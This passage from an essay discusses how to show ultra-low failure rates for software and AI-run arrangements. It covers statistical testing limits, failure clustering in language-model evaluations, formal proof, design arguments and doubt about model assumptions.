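Someone would still have to write 11 billion disputes that represented the next million years, and check the rulings with fewer errors than the system was allowed. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed their argument after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They acknowledge that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible, but say the doubt is now whether the test equipment and the judge of correct answers can be trusted. They still consider their original message valid, but deny having set a fixed numerical limit, since the evidence available differs from system to system.

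For language models, the choice of test cases matters even more than their number. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failure rates from repeated runs, treating each as an independent trial. But in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that failures cluster on particular inputs. In one family of arithmetic problems, about 82% of the failures of a version of gpt-oss-20b occurred on problems containing the fraction 2/7. Majority voting, which removes only random errors, made the clustering stronger. A million runs without a failure on problems lacking that fraction would have given false reassurance.

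Kim and colleagues used the clustering to speed up testing. Their method learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples those more often and corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. However, it has to find some failures before it can learn which inputs to sample more often, and the researchers left out cases where failures were too rare. Even a 156-fold gain would only reduce 30 million years to about 190,000.

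### Proof and arguments from design

A formal proof can provide evidence that a program has no faults of a certain kind. If it has none, the hazard from such faults is zero at every age. Someone who is justifiably 90% confident of this can give the program at least a 90% chance of never failing for that reason, however long it runs. A bound on the failure rate can't support the same conclusion, because even a tiny constant hazard accumulates over time. Littlewood and Strigini urge engineers to distinguish evidence that a system is perfect from evidence that it fails rarely.

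A proof may contain a mistake. More fundamentally, it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. A programmer might prove that a board's software never changes the water shares without the required votes, but the proof would not show that the votes were genuine or that the gauges measured the river correctly. *Design for Validation* adds that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. Large learned models are poorly suited to it, and Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody could yet prove the design of machine-learning software correct, despite intense research. A small, separate program that blocks forbidden actions is a more realistic candidate for verification.

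It is also hard to justify the 90%. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor began with no opinion about its success rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Eight successes give 90%. But a success here means a system that achieved a near-zero failure rate, which nobody could have confirmed. In 2011 they complained that engineers still did not record how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

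One can argue from a system's design that its hazard is near zero because it is simple, differs only slightly from a trusted system, or has separate safeguards. Such arguments can show that known causes of failure would have to occur together to make the system fail. If two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 emergencies, both should fail in the same emergency once in 100 million, provided that they fail independently, which ordinary testing cannot confirm at such low rates. Small changes to a trusted design help only if each one leaves the rest of the system working as before.

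Regulators face this problem too. Littlewood and Strigini criticise aviation guidance that set no numerical limit for software errors and relied on good development practice instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate statistically.

### What each side has to assume

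A short record can refute a claim of near-zero hazard more easily than it can confirm one. If an arrangement's hazard were 1 in 10 million a year, it would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing within its first century, so a single failure in that time would be strong evidence against the claim. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that experiments can show that a model of joint software failure is inaccurate, but not that it is accurate at ultra-low failure rates.

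This advantage does not extend to sceptics who expect decay to begin much later. A century without failure is as consistent with collapse from outdated rules after 50,000 years as it is with permanence. To support a forecast of such a late collapse, a sceptic needs a model of what accumulates, why maintenance misses it and how quickly it raises the hazard. The ageing of premodern states is evidence only to the extent that its causes would also affect an arrangement run by AI systems.

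Doubt about a model's assumptions often matters more than the probability it produces. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to account for this doubt by estimating the chance that the assumptions hold and counting every case where they don't as a failure. Finnveden calculated that his five storage sites had a 99.96% chance of avoiding a simultaneous loss for a billion years. If his assumptions have a 90% chance of being right, the cautious figure is just under 90%, and adding a sixth site would hardly change it.

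Doubt about the model also weakens predictions of decay. Suppose a sceptic's model gives an arrangement a one in a million chance of lasting a million years, and the sceptic is 90% confident in the model. If the model is wrong, maintenance might work, so the sceptic cannot rule out an overall chance of survival close to 10%.
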